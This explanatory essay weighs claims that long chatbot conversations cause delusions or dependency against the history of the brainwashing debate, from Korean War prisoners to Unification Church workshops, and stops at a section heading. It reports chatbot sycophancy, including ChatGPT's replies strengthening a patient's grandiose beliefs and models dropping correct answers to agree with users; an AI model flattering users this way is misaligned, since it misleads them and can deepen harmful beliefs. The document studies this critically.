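# Can long AI conversations destabilise users? What the brainwashing debate teaches

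## The claim about chatbots and the terms needed to test it

Since 2025, patients, families, clinicians and lawyers have claimed that weeks of intensive conversation with an AI chatbot can leave a person deluded, dependent on the chatbot, or both. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. From the 1950s to the 1990s, psychiatrists, sociologists and courts disputed a similar claim, that a technique of persuasion they called brainwashing could override a person's judgement. That dispute left a long record of which kinds of evidence survived scrutiny.

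In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard warned that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to them. His recent case report, *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), illustrates the newer claim. It describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. The man used ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then began consulting it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies consistently strengthened these beliefs. He wrote to politicians, behaved more and more erratically and entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

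Users tell such stories themselves, as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, and officials have responded to them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 letter in which the US National Association of Attorneys General warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" output endangers the public. The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and most worry about harms to patients, including dependence on chatbots, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

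### The basic terms

A delusion is a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines it in nearly the same way, and the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, adds that the person's culture does not share the belief. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that such definitions struggle to separate delusions from superstition, religious experience and conspiracy theories. In practice, clinicians grade how firmly a belief is held. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies early psychosis, describes a scale from 0 to 6 on which only a 6, complete conviction, counts as a delusion. Scores of 3 to 5 mark ideas that cause trouble but leave some room for doubt. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that delusional beliefs are fairly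 common in the general population, and that the clinically significant ones are marked by greater preoccupation, conviction and distress.

The distinction matters for some of the best-known chatbot stories. McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* retells the case of Allan Brooks, an Ontario father who spent weeks convinced that he had discovered a threat to the security of financial institutions. He let go of the idea after a different chatbot contradicted it. Since a contrary answer could dislodge the belief, it was arguably not a delusion in the strict sense, whatever damage it did to his life.

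Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) or disordered thought. It occurs in several illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A first episode is a person's first psychotic illness. Girgis counts any one of the main symptoms as psychosis, so delusions alone are enough. Nielsen and Osler observe that diagnostic manuals usually don't define the word, which partly explains why specialists disagree about whether chatbot cases count as psychosis.

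Dependency here means reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people or activities. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is building a questionnaire for problematic use, which he describes in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. He borrows questions usually asked about gambling, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed, and adds questions about whether they can still finish tasks without a chatbot and whether they would rather talk to it than to family or friends. Sarma does not think any one of the new signs is a problem by itself. Someone can be dependent without holding any false beliefs, so evidence for the dependency half of the claim does not support the delusion half.

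Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Au Yeung and colleagues attribute it to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to favour highly rated answers. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, right or wrong. In SycEval, a test of mathematics and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistaken belief about 15% of the time.

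A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for cases where people become "dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs", and treats it as another name for AI psychosis. But high confidence is a weaker criterion than fixed belief, and much weaker than illness.

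### Why clinicians dislike the label "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a popular label that no manual recognises as a diagnosis. *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, published by JMIR Publications, reports that about 62% of the members who answered a poll in early 2026 called the phenomenon "misleading, but concerning", while 20% called it simply concerning and 8.5% overblown. The poll drew only 97 submissions, from people already interested in digital psychiatry, so it is at best a rough guide to professional opinion.

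Sarma objects to the wording because it implies causation. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which means that AI use and psychosis occurred together but leaves open why. Au Yeung and colleagues use the same term for the same reason.

Other critics object to the word "psychosis". *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (O'Toole, 2025) quotes a Wired article in which James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, calls the term "a misnomer" and suggests "AI delusional disorder" instead. The reported symptoms support his view. Au Yeung and colleagues compared published accounts with the diagnostic manuals' list of psychotic symptoms and found many delusions, few hallucinations and little of the incoherent speech that clinicians look for in schizophrenia.

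Nielsen and Osler also complain that the label is too broad, covering people whose existing illness got worse, people who fell ill for the first time and people who fell in love with a chatbot. They argue that a shared topic is a poor basis for a diagnosis. The conviction that the neighbours are spying, for example, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, makes a more practical objection. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he recalls reading the news stories and expecting a wave of patients who never came. He says people now apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, so any genuine cases of AI-induced illness get lost among the rest.

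Au Yeung and colleagues make a case for the label. A name prompts doctors to ask about chatbot use, much as adding gaming disorder to ICD-11 drew attention to problem gaming. Agreed criteria would let researchers count the same thing in different places, and regulators could log harms as they log drug side effects. Most of these benefits seem to require a shared definition more than a new disease. For example, a hospital can record chatbot use in every new case of psychosis without first deciding what part the chatbot played.

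### Four explanations for one patient

Anna, an invented patient, is 22 and has used a chatbot for coursework since September. In early March she starts talking with it for five hours a night. In April she tells her sister that it has chosen her to carry a message to humanity, and in May her parents bring her to hospital. At least four explanations fit these events.

The timing could be a coincidence, if Anna was going to fall ill that spring anyway and took to the chatbot for unrelated reasons. In that case, the date her heavy use began doesn't help predict when she fell ill, and taking the chatbot away won't change the course of her illness. A shared cause is easier to mistake for harm from the chatbot. For example, a bereavement might disrupt her sleep and also lead her to the chatbot for comfort.

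Alternatively, the illness may have driven the use, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports Sarma's comparison with a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania. Similarly, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often turn to search engines early on with questions about their delusional perceptions. If Anna's illness came first, her family should be able to recall trouble from February, before the long nights began, such as poor sleep or odd suspicions about her flatmates. In that case, she would still be ill without the chatbot and would find another outlet. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural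 powers. He says that if the chatbot is removed, the schizophrenia will probably continue to develop.

Amplification means worsening a delusion that is already present or forming. Anna again shows signs in February, but from March she deteriorates faster or further than she otherwise would have. Torous describes how this might happen to someone who had been managing an established illness well. A make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night, and they withdraw from other people. Stopping should help such a patient up to a point, but the original illness would remain. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center put 64% of their 28 chatbot-linked cases in this category and rarely found that a chatbot had set off new symptoms.

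Induction, the most serious possibility, means that the chatbot caused a delusion in someone who would not otherwise have had one. On this explanation, Anna was well in February, the idea of a message formed during the conversations, and she would have finished her degree without them. The belief should fade when she stops using the chatbot and should not return unless she starts again. Torous and his colleagues call this the "catalyst" role, and he considers it very rare. They also describe a chatbot as the "object" of a delusion, or as its "co-author" when its replies encourage risky actions. Those two terms describe what a belief is about or how it developed, so either can apply under any of the four explanations.

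In practice, the stopping test is weaker than it sounds. Girgis holds that psychosis does not reverse once conviction is complete, though medication can control it. If he is right, an induced delusion could persist after someone stops using the chatbot, and Anna's failure to improve would prove little. Recovery is also ambiguous, because people tend to stop using the chatbot at about the time they enter hospital, where they also sleep, take medicine and talk to other people. A chatbot could plausibly have induced the illness of Østergaard's patient, who had a clean history and recovered fully. But manic episodes end, first episodes are common at his age, and rising mania could itself have led him to spend many of those hours with ChatGPT.

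Timing is more promising. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests that chat transcripts can give a more detailed and accurately dated record of how a belief developed than any relative could from memory. The record covers only what Anna typed, so it may leave out a bad week in February. The paper concludes that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

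### From one case to a general claim

Lawyers and epidemiologists separate two questions that a phrase like "the chatbot did this to her" combines. General causation is whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's harm. Heavy chatbot use might be able to induce delusions in some people and still have played no part in Anna's.

Both questions depend on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause is present. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1% in the general population and 9% for the child of a parent who has it, and says it mostly appears between the ages of 15 and 21. Any habit common at that age will therefore come before many first episodes.

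To take invented numbers, suppose a country has one million heavy chatbot users, and that 3 in every 10,000 people like them have a first episode each year whether or not they use chatbots. Then 300 heavy users will fall ill this year even if chatbots are harmless. A newspaper could print accurate stories about 20 of them without telling readers anything about the cause.

Now suppose researchers count every case and find 600, double the expected 300. That would be evidence for general causation, provided the illness had not caused the heavy use. But about 300 of the 600 people would have fallen ill anyway. From the count alone, the odds are roughly even that Anna is one of those 300, and only the details of her own history could change those odds.

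The newspaper's 20 stories are also subject to selection bias, an error that arises when the way people come to be studied is connected with the outcome. Reporters called these people because they had fallen ill, and nobody interviewed the hundreds of thousands of heavy users who stayed well. Augustin and colleagues see the same problem in the published cases, which involve people whose experiences were bad enough to reach a clinic or the press. Since nobody knows how many intensive users were unaffected, the cases cannot show how common such harm is. Selection can also hide harm. Torous's clinic sees people who seek psychiatric care, so it would miss someone who lost three weeks to a delusional spiral and recovered at home.

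### Why compare this with brainwashing

Brainwashing is the popular word for changing someone's beliefs by a technique said to overcome their capacity to choose. Scholars have also called this alleged process "coercive persuasion" and "thought reform". The comparison with chatbots is useful because the two claims are similar in structure and met similar problems. In both, talk is supposed to override the judgement of people who had seemed capable of exercising it. The first evidence for both came from people already harmed, or from their families, with little information about those who had gone through the same thing and come out unchanged. Courts also wanted expert opinions before researchers had settled much, so American judges had to decide whether testimony about brainwashing rested on accepted science.

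The differences are large, though. Anna has no captor and can close the window. No group surrounds her, rewards her for agreeing or shuns her for leaving. Her chatbot is a commercial product, and it leaves a complete transcript unless someone deletes it. Nobody had such a record of a prison camp interrogation or a weekend at a religious retreat. The influence may also run in a different direction. Captors and recruiters had a doctrine to pass on, but Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to transmit, and a sycophantic one mostly returns the user's idea in a more elaborate and confident form. They still think that, for previously healthy people, ideological capture in groups and cults is a better comparison than schizophrenia, because nobody is left to disagree in either the group or the chatbot conversation.

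## American prisoners in Korea and the first theories of brainwashing

In 1951 the American journalist Edward Hunter published *Brainwashing in Red China*. Lifton explains in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) that Hunter took the word from Chinese informants, who used the colloquial phrase *hsi nao* ("wash brain") for what the Communists officially called "thought reform". After taking power in 1949, the Communists ran this programme nationwide, making people confess past wrongs and then re-educating them in Communist doctrine. Kent and Lindquist (2019) note in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* that Hunter was also a CIA employee.

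The word spread because Americans soon had to explain the conduct of their own prisoners of war. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, captured airmen falsely confessed to waging germ warfare. Other prisoners praised the enemy on the radio or signed peace petitions, and when the war ended 21 Americans refused to go home. According to Melton, in *Brainwashing and the Cults*, Hunter's explanation was that the Chinese had discovered an intense new process that could alter its victims' outlook. The House Committee on Un-American Activities took Hunter seriously enough to consult him, and published the consultation as *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* in 1958.

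Popular accounts went further, and some attributed brainwashing to the conditioning experiments of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. An encyclopedia entry, *Brainwashing (Debate)*, cites the 1962 film *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which captors use hypnosis and drugs to turn an American prisoner into a robotlike agent. By then people were using the word loosely. Lifton mentions an American visitor to Moscow who thought the Russians were brainwashing expectant mothers into natural childbirth. Even the CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* said that people applied the term uncritically to everything from mass education to interrogation.

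### How many prisoners stayed or collaborated

Korean War Educator and Infoplease's *American Prisoners of War* both report that 7,140 Americans were captured and 4,418 returned. Another 2,701 died in captivity, which leaves the 21 who stayed. An appendix to the US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *Prisoners of War*, confirms that number and adds that 23 men initially refused to return, but two changed their minds. So about one survivor in 210 stayed. The Army counts only 3,746 Americans in the two prisoner exchanges, presumably because others had escaped or been freed earlier, but even on that figure only about one in 180 stayed.

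Hinkle and Wolff, physicians who advised the Department of Defense, offered a mundane explanation for the 21 in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956). They concluded that few of these men had any real interest in Communism. Fellow prisoners regarded most of them as informers and collaborators, so the men had good reason to expect charges at home, and the Chinese promised them an education and a better living. Several years later, eleven of them asked to come back, according to *Brainwashing (Debate)*.

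Refusals were far more common among Chinese prisoners held by the UN. By the Army's count, 14,704 refused to go home and 6,670 returned. PBS (2004) describes frequent fights in the camps between men who wanted to return and men who didn't, so some of these choices may not have been free. Still, if refusing to go home were a sign of brainwashing, these figures would imply that the UN camps were much more effective at it than the camps that held Americans.

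Collaboration was more common than defection, but estimates of its extent depend on what counts as collaboration. *Brainwashing in Korea*, a 1957 newspaper report, says an Air Force surgeon told a civic club that about 70% of captured American soldiers became traitors. Schein (1960), in *Brainwashing*, reports that estimates of the share of prisoners who collaborated at least once ranged from 10% to 70%, and considers such figures close to meaningless. For example, the camps sent a prisoner's letters home only if he put peace propaganda in them, so a man could count as a collaborator for trying to write to his family. The surgeon also said that about half the prisoners had simply lain down and died, mostly from "broken hearts". Schein describes a first winter with so little food, medicine and shelter that more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months.

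Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found almost no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war. The Chinese were more effective at breaking up groups. They separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader and used so many informers that prisoners stopped trusting their friends. Most men withdrew into themselves. With nobody to ask for advice, they often failed to see how their captors would use a statement or a signature.

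### How interrogators got false confessions

The germ warfare confessions were the most alarming part of the story. Hinkle and Wolff count 78 airmen whom interrogators in North Korea pressed to confess, of whom 38 did. The interrogators used cold, hunger, sleeplessness, beatings and mock firing squads, but some men held out through months of brutality while others gave in when barely threatened. Air Force researchers found no link between resistance and rank, education, religion or length of service. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the interrogators had a near-irresistible technique, because using more of it should have produced more confessions.

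Hinkle and Wolff traced the methods to ordinary police practice, much of it older than the Russian Revolution. The Soviet police, whose methods the Chinese adapted, began by leaving a suspect alone, tired and unsure of his fate. Eventually he badly needed someone to talk to, and only the interrogator was available. The interrogator let the suspect talk about his life, picked out the episodes he was ashamed of, and rewarded some answers while rejecting others. Then the interrogator suggested a half-truth that the suspect could just about accept, and accepting it was his only way out.

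Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) draws on interviews with the 235 Air Force men who returned from Chinese captivity. About half had faced attempts to extract a false confession. Biderman sorted the pressures into eight methods: isolation, control over what the prisoner could perceive, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power, degradation and the enforcement of trivial rules. He left torture off the list because attempts that involved violence were particularly likely to fail. Making a man stand at attention for days helped the interrogator, partly because the prisoner seemed to be fighting his own body rather than his captor.

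Biderman also distinguished getting a prisoner to comply from teaching him what to comply with. Interrogators rarely said what they wanted, so the prisoner had to guess his crime, invent the details, fit them to other prisoners' inventions and show the right kind of remorse. Some prisoners who seemed to be resisting had failed to work out what the interrogator wanted. Biderman thought outsiders found the confessions so mysterious because they misunderstood this long process of guessing and correction. None of the airmen became the fully repentant criminal the Chinese had in mind.

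Biderman worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in its men appearing to have resisted. A mysterious new weapon, however, would have given the men who confessed a good excuse. He reported that there was "nothing new or spectacular" to find.

### How a prison could change beliefs

Better evidence for real changes of belief came from Western civilians held in Chinese prisons. A few crossed into Hong Kong after up to four years in prison. They looked fit and sane, but praised their captors and called themselves spies. Schein explained such cases with a three-stage model of unfreezing, changing and refreezing.

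Unfreezing weakens whatever supports a person's old outlook. The prisoner received no letters and was called by a number. He shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and believed he was guilty. They shouted at him for hours, and when he was in manacles he needed their help to eat. Hinkle and Wolff add that lectures alone could take up 56 hours a week.

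The prisoner began to change when he realised that some of his cellmates were sincere. He grew close to one or two of them and started to judge his own past by their standards. By those standards, for example, a letter he had once written to friends about a trip through farmland might count as giving economic information to an enemy, which made him a kind of spy. Once he said so, the others accepted him and his isolation ended.

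Refreezing means that a person's new views become integrated with his other beliefs and that the people around him support those views. A Westerner on his way home was about to lose that support.

Schein guessed that no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full process of thought reform. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) studied only fifteen of them, all American civilians, selected because they had felt its full force and had either yielded or successfully resisted. A sample chosen this way can show how a conversion unfolds, but not how often one happens.

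The prisoners' backgrounds also mattered. Hinkle and Wolff found that, before their arrest, the "successfully brain-washed" had rebelled against their parents' way of life, had few ties at home, spoke fluent Chinese and mostly found socialist ideas attractive. They had also turned down the chance to leave China after the revolution, mostly because they sympathised with it. Prison turned this sympathy into commitment, which is closer to amplifying a belief than to inducing one. Soviet camps also had modest results with German prisoners. About 10% developed any sympathy for Communism, and some of them probably had it before capture, since Germany had had a large Communist party before Hitler.

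### Lifton's interviews and his eight themes

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had examined returning prisoners of war, spent 17 months in Hong Kong interviewing 40 people who had been through thought reform in China. Twenty-five were Westerners from Chinese prisons: 13 missionaries (12 of them Catholic priests), four businessmen, two journalists, two physicians, a research scholar, a professor, a sea captain and a housewife. Five of these Westerners were American and two were women. He typically spent 15 to 20 hours with each, often starting within days of their release. The other 15 were Chinese intellectuals, mostly refugees, who had gone through reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Many had left China because they disliked the experience, so the Chinese part of the sample almost certainly under-represents people on whom thought reform worked.

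From these interviews Lifton drew eight themes that he thought marked any "totalist" environment, meaning one that demands all-or-nothing commitment to an ideology:

1. Milieu control: the authorities control what people hear, read and say, and try to reach even their private thoughts.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders provoke behaviour and feelings that seem spontaneous, in the name of a higher purpose.
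3. The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, and people must keep purging themselves of faults, which leaves them guilty and ashamed.
4. The cult of confession: people confess constantly, sometimes to things they never did, and have no right to keep anything private.
5. The "sacred science": nobody may question the doctrine, which also claims to be scientifically exact.
6. Loading the language: stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" shut down difficult thoughts.
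7. Doctrine over person: when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist and who does not.

Lifton offered his list of eight themes to answer people who asked whether some other institution was "just like" brainwashing. The themes describe an environment and the strains it puts on people, but they don't predict how many people will come to believe the doctrine. An environment could have all eight and still convert hardly anyone.

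### What lasted after release

Release removed the guards, the cellmates and the propaganda all at once, so it was a rough test of what happens when the influence stops, which is hard to test with chatbot users. Hinkle and Wolff report that former prisoners talked to friends, read old newspapers and magazines, and within months held roughly their earlier beliefs. Even the most "brain-washed" stayed openly pro-Communist for several months at most, and most of them then returned to their earlier, milder sympathies. Hinkle and Wolff allow that a small proportion of converts changed permanently.

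Lifton followed up with his Western subjects three or four years later. He judged only one of the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, to be a true convert. Most had become harsher about Communism than before prison. Schein saw more variety among the Americans who had come out under Communist influence. Several wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, several wavered between the two sides, and several still thought they had been guilty.

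This is good evidence that the prisoners' minds were not permanently rewired. It is weaker evidence that they never believed what they said, because going home exposed them to strong pressure to change back. Schein's model implies that a new belief will fade if nobody around the person shares it. Some of these people might well have kept their new views if they had stayed in Peking.

Lifton found lasting fear and guilt even in people who had long since rejected Communism. One priest, who gave rousing lectures about his imprisonment, admitted that for months after his release the sight of a stairway had made him think of suicide. Other subjects felt the ordeal had made them stronger, and some felt both effects.

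On his follow-up visits, Lifton also found that memories could change a great deal. Bishop Barker, another of his subjects, came to say that he had always outwitted his captors. Lifton knew this was inaccurate because he had interviewed him soon after his release. A researcher who met the bishop only later might have recorded a case of complete resistance.

According to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, the CIA tried to brainwash people in experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, using pain, sensory deprivation and hypnosis. The experiments destabilised people but did not implant new attitudes or values.

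### Two meanings of one word

None of these researchers denied that thought reform existed. Lifton called it "one of the most powerful efforts at human manipulation ever undertaken", but he rejected the image of an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" method. Schein likewise concluded that the techniques were "not diabolical, new, or irresistible". Kent and Lindquist, who are more sympathetic to the concept than Melton is, point out that scholars use "brainwashing" both for a social programme and for a psychological condition. China plainly ran such a programme, but the prison studies mostly suggest that it did not produce the condition Hunter's readers feared, in which a person can no longer choose.

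The researchers' views on captivity are more open to argument. Melton, a critic of later brainwashing theories, says that Lifton and Schein both considered physical confinement or its equivalent a necessary condition. That fits Schein, who thought the essential step was forcing someone into a position where he could not escape the persuasion. It fits Lifton less well, because he meant his themes to apply to any environment and his Chinese subjects had not been in prison, although they lived under a government that could imprison them.

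Later writers could therefore cite the prison research when they accused religious groups of brainwashing members who were free to leave. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had studied returned prisoners of war with Schein, made a version of that argument in court. Lifton wrote in a 1989 preface that cults used patterns of thought reform "akin to" those he had described. He had heard that "deprogrammers", who tried to break members' attachment to such groups, were using his chapter on the eight themes. Cult leaders were apparently studying it too, to argue that it did not describe them.

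## The Unification Church: how many recruits stayed, and what that says about brainwashing

*Religious Movements* (1986), by the sociologist Eileen Barker, notes that the press of the 1970s wrote about the Unification Church more than about any other new religion. Outsiders called its members Moonies, after their founder, the South Korean businessman Sun Myung Moon, though Barker says members had come to find the name derogatory. They believed that Moon was the Messiah, and many of them lived communally, worked full-time for the church and were ready to marry people they had never met. Chinese prisons had mostly failed to brainwash people even with guards, so anyone who accused the church of brainwashing had to explain how it could succeed with members who were not prisoners.

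The usual explanation was that the church had inherited a better method. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson summarises the theory that a "psychotechnology" began in the Soviet purge trials, that the Chinese refined it, and that religious groups were now using it to trap the young. Melton quotes *Snapping*, a popular book by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, which described converts so short of food and sleep that they were "no longer capable of thinking for themselves". The first recruits to the new religions were mostly white, middle-class and well educated, according to *Brainwashing (Debate)*, and their parents could rarely see any other reason for the change.

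### What happened at a workshop

Recruiters approached strangers in the street and invited them to a meal or a lecture, and then to a residential workshop, usually for a weekend. A reporter for The Spectator (1981) who joined a minibus trip from London to the church's estate near Swindon wrote that many young people went on such trips thinking their hosts were Unitarians or something similar. Once there, guests were never alone, and members showered them with compliments, a practice that became known as "love-bombing". According to a review of Barker's research in The Spectator (1984), someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

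Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, also observed a workshop, where the organisers discouraged any conversation that strayed from the day's themes. After talking to members around the country, he concluded that about half of those who joined in the early 1970s had come in through deception. Deception matters morally because a person who thinks the hosts are Unitarians cannot make an informed choice about the trip to Swindon. It explains less about what came later, since people who had moved in and were raising money for Moon presumably knew by then whose church it was.

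The pressure could still be strong. One Columbia University student spent a week at the church's seminary in Barrytown, New York, after two months of lectures on its doctrine. The student already opposed the doctrine and loathed the church's politics, but within two days began to doubt beliefs held since the age of thirteen. The party included five sceptics, and as far as the student knew, none joined. One of the five, Charlie, had a psychotic episode on the sixth evening. About a dozen members gathered round him and persuaded him to stay for the next workshop, a 21-day one, then expelled him when he got worse that night. His story has the same possible explanations as that of the invented patient Anna, and there is not even a transcript.

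### Barker's count of a thousand guests

The church gave access to Barker, who taught at the London School of Economics, partly because it was unhappy with its critics' sources. In an essay on her career, Barker (2011) recalls that a member came to see her about a sociologist who was going to give a conference paper on the church, and whose only sources on it were the media and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the sociologist had little alternative, since the church did not let researchers in. The member asked whether she would do a study if the church let her in, and she began one about two years later.

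British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of surveys, lists questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend them, all from 1978 and 1979. Barker published her main results in *The making of a Moonie* (1984). The most important is a count of what became of about a thousand people after their first workshop. Lalich gives the figures for each stage in *On the Brainwashing Controversy*, although she rejects Barker's conclusion. The Spectator's review gives a slightly lower figure for the last stage.

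| Stage | Out of 1,000 first-time guests |
|---|---|
| Went on to the next workshop | about 333 |
| Said they would join | about 100 |
| Were full-time members two years later | 40 to 50 |

Lalich reports that about 70 still had some connection with the church after two years. Barker herself says that 90% did not join and that most of those who did had left within two years, which fits the lower figure of 40 better. All of these percentages are based on people who had already agreed to attend. Converts would be a much smaller share of everyone whom a recruiter stopped in the street.

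Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership adequately. She based this on both the count and a definition of choice, which she repeats in a later paper. By that definition, people choose when they can foresee more than one option and use their own past experience and values to decide between them. If a workshop simply overpowered people, their experience and values should have mattered little, and most guests should have joined after hearing the same lectures and getting the same compliments, but nine out of ten went home.

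Critics of the new religions had a second theory, that only weak or disturbed people joined. Barker's review cites psychological studies, including Galanter's, that compared converts and former members with the general population and found little evidence for this theory. So the few who joined were not obviously ill beforehand, which leaves open why they joined when the others didn't.

Other groups showed a similar pattern. *Brainwashing (Debate)* reports that studies of the new religions generally found low recruitment and high turnover, and that movements got worse at recruiting over time. If they had a powerful technique, their recruiting should have improved with practice.

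Lalich, a sociologist who had spent years in a political cult, thinks the same numbers show how effective the recruiters were. Within two or three weeks of meeting a stranger in the street, one guest in ten agreed to change their life completely. She compares this with the evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, where 2% to 5% of the audience came forward to "make a decision for Christ" and well under 1% remained converted. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person who gives up a weekend is already more interested than someone who comes along for an evening. But Moon's converts were supposed to become missionaries, while Graham's could go back to their jobs and families. A 4% yield is high for that kind of commitment, which suggests that the workshops influenced people a great deal, though not that they were hard to resist.

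Barker's figures also come from Britain. The church's camp at Boonville in California had a reputation for more systematic and successful recruitment, and some British members thought their American counterparts were fanatics. A larger share of the people who attended the camp may well have joined.

A low yield also doesn't prove that nobody was overpowered. Most people who gamble never become addicted, but some do. Barker's results are strong evidence against the theory in *Snapping* that the process works on almost anyone. They are consistent with a weaker theory that it works on a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

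### Why former members told a different story

According to Barker, people who believed in brainwashing had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Ted Patrick, who invented deprogramming in the early 1970s, described it in his book *Let Our Children Go*. *Brainwashing (Debate)* explains that he and his imitators abducted members, held them in isolation and had relatives and former members argue with them for long periods. This worked fairly well, particularly on recent recruits who had few close ties to the group. The entry also notes that deprogramming closely resembled the process it was meant to reverse.

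Deprogramming had considerable public sympathy, especially after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana. Two months later, in a poll of Washington, DC residents about various religious movements, almost a third said they would be willing to see members forced back to their families. One person in ten claimed to have heard of a group the pollster had invented, and more than a quarter disapproved of it. Barker found no mention of Jones's Peoples Temple in the critics' literature from before the deaths, so their warnings had been little use as predictions.

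Barker's review reports that research had repeatedly found that deprogrammed members condemned their old group more harshly than those who had left on their own. One possible reason is that deprogrammers taught them to. Someone who has been told for days that he was brainwashed has a ready explanation for the episode that spares him the blame. Another is that parents hired deprogrammers mainly in the worst cases, so these members had suffered more. Comparing the two groups afterwards cannot distinguish between these explanations. Barker adds that most people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective with time, as Lifton found with his bishop.

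Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested a more varied sample of 50 members and former members of several groups, all of whom had contacted them about deprogramming. Some were members who feared deprogramming, some had returned to their group after it, some had left after it, and some had left without it. The four sets differed in how long they had belonged, how they saw deprogramming and how hard they resisted it, and whether their parents were still married. The researchers found no insanity or mental illness "in the legal sense" in any of them.

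This result is evidence against the claim that membership by itself made people incompetent. It is weak evidence about harm, because a person can be miserable, dependent or even deluded without meeting a legal test of insanity. The sample was also unusual. Parents were then asking courts for custody of their adult children, so members who feared deprogramming had a strong reason to contact a psychiatrist and appear sane. We can't estimate from these 50 people how common any problem was among members in general.

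Former members' testimony should not be dismissed altogether. Kent and Lindquist describe a 1996 study by the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, which compared 176 believers, 105 people who had left, and 109 members of non-religious communes. The leavers' answers were as consistent as those of the other two groups. People can repeat the same mistaken account, so this doesn't show that the answers were accurate, but it does undermine the idea that people who leave a religion are especially unreliable witnesses. Even honest former members, however, cannot tell us how many people were unaffected.

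### What a clinic would see

An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 10,000 people attend a weekend workshop and 20 of them have a severe breakdown within a year. Twelve of the 20 would have had one anyway, because some young adults in any group of this size fall ill. So the workshop caused eight breakdowns, or one for every 1,250 people who attended.

A psychiatrist nearby runs a clinic for former members. Fifteen of the 20 guests who broke down come to see her, all severely ill, along with five guests who are only unhappy about the time they wasted. If she thinks these 20 patients are typical of everyone who attended the workshop, she will estimate the risk of a breakdown at 75%. In fact, 0.2% of guests broke down, and 0.08% did so because of the workshop. Even accurate case notes would not correct her mistake, because they leave out the 9,980 guests who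 never made an appointment.

Barker's study, by contrast, is good evidence about how many people join and stay, but very poor evidence about rare harm. Among 1,000 guests there would be about two severe breakdowns, and at least one would probably have happened anyway, so no researcher could detect the workshop's effect. Clinical cases are better evidence of what such harm looks like, but they can't show how common it is.

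### Zablocki's theory of why people can't leave

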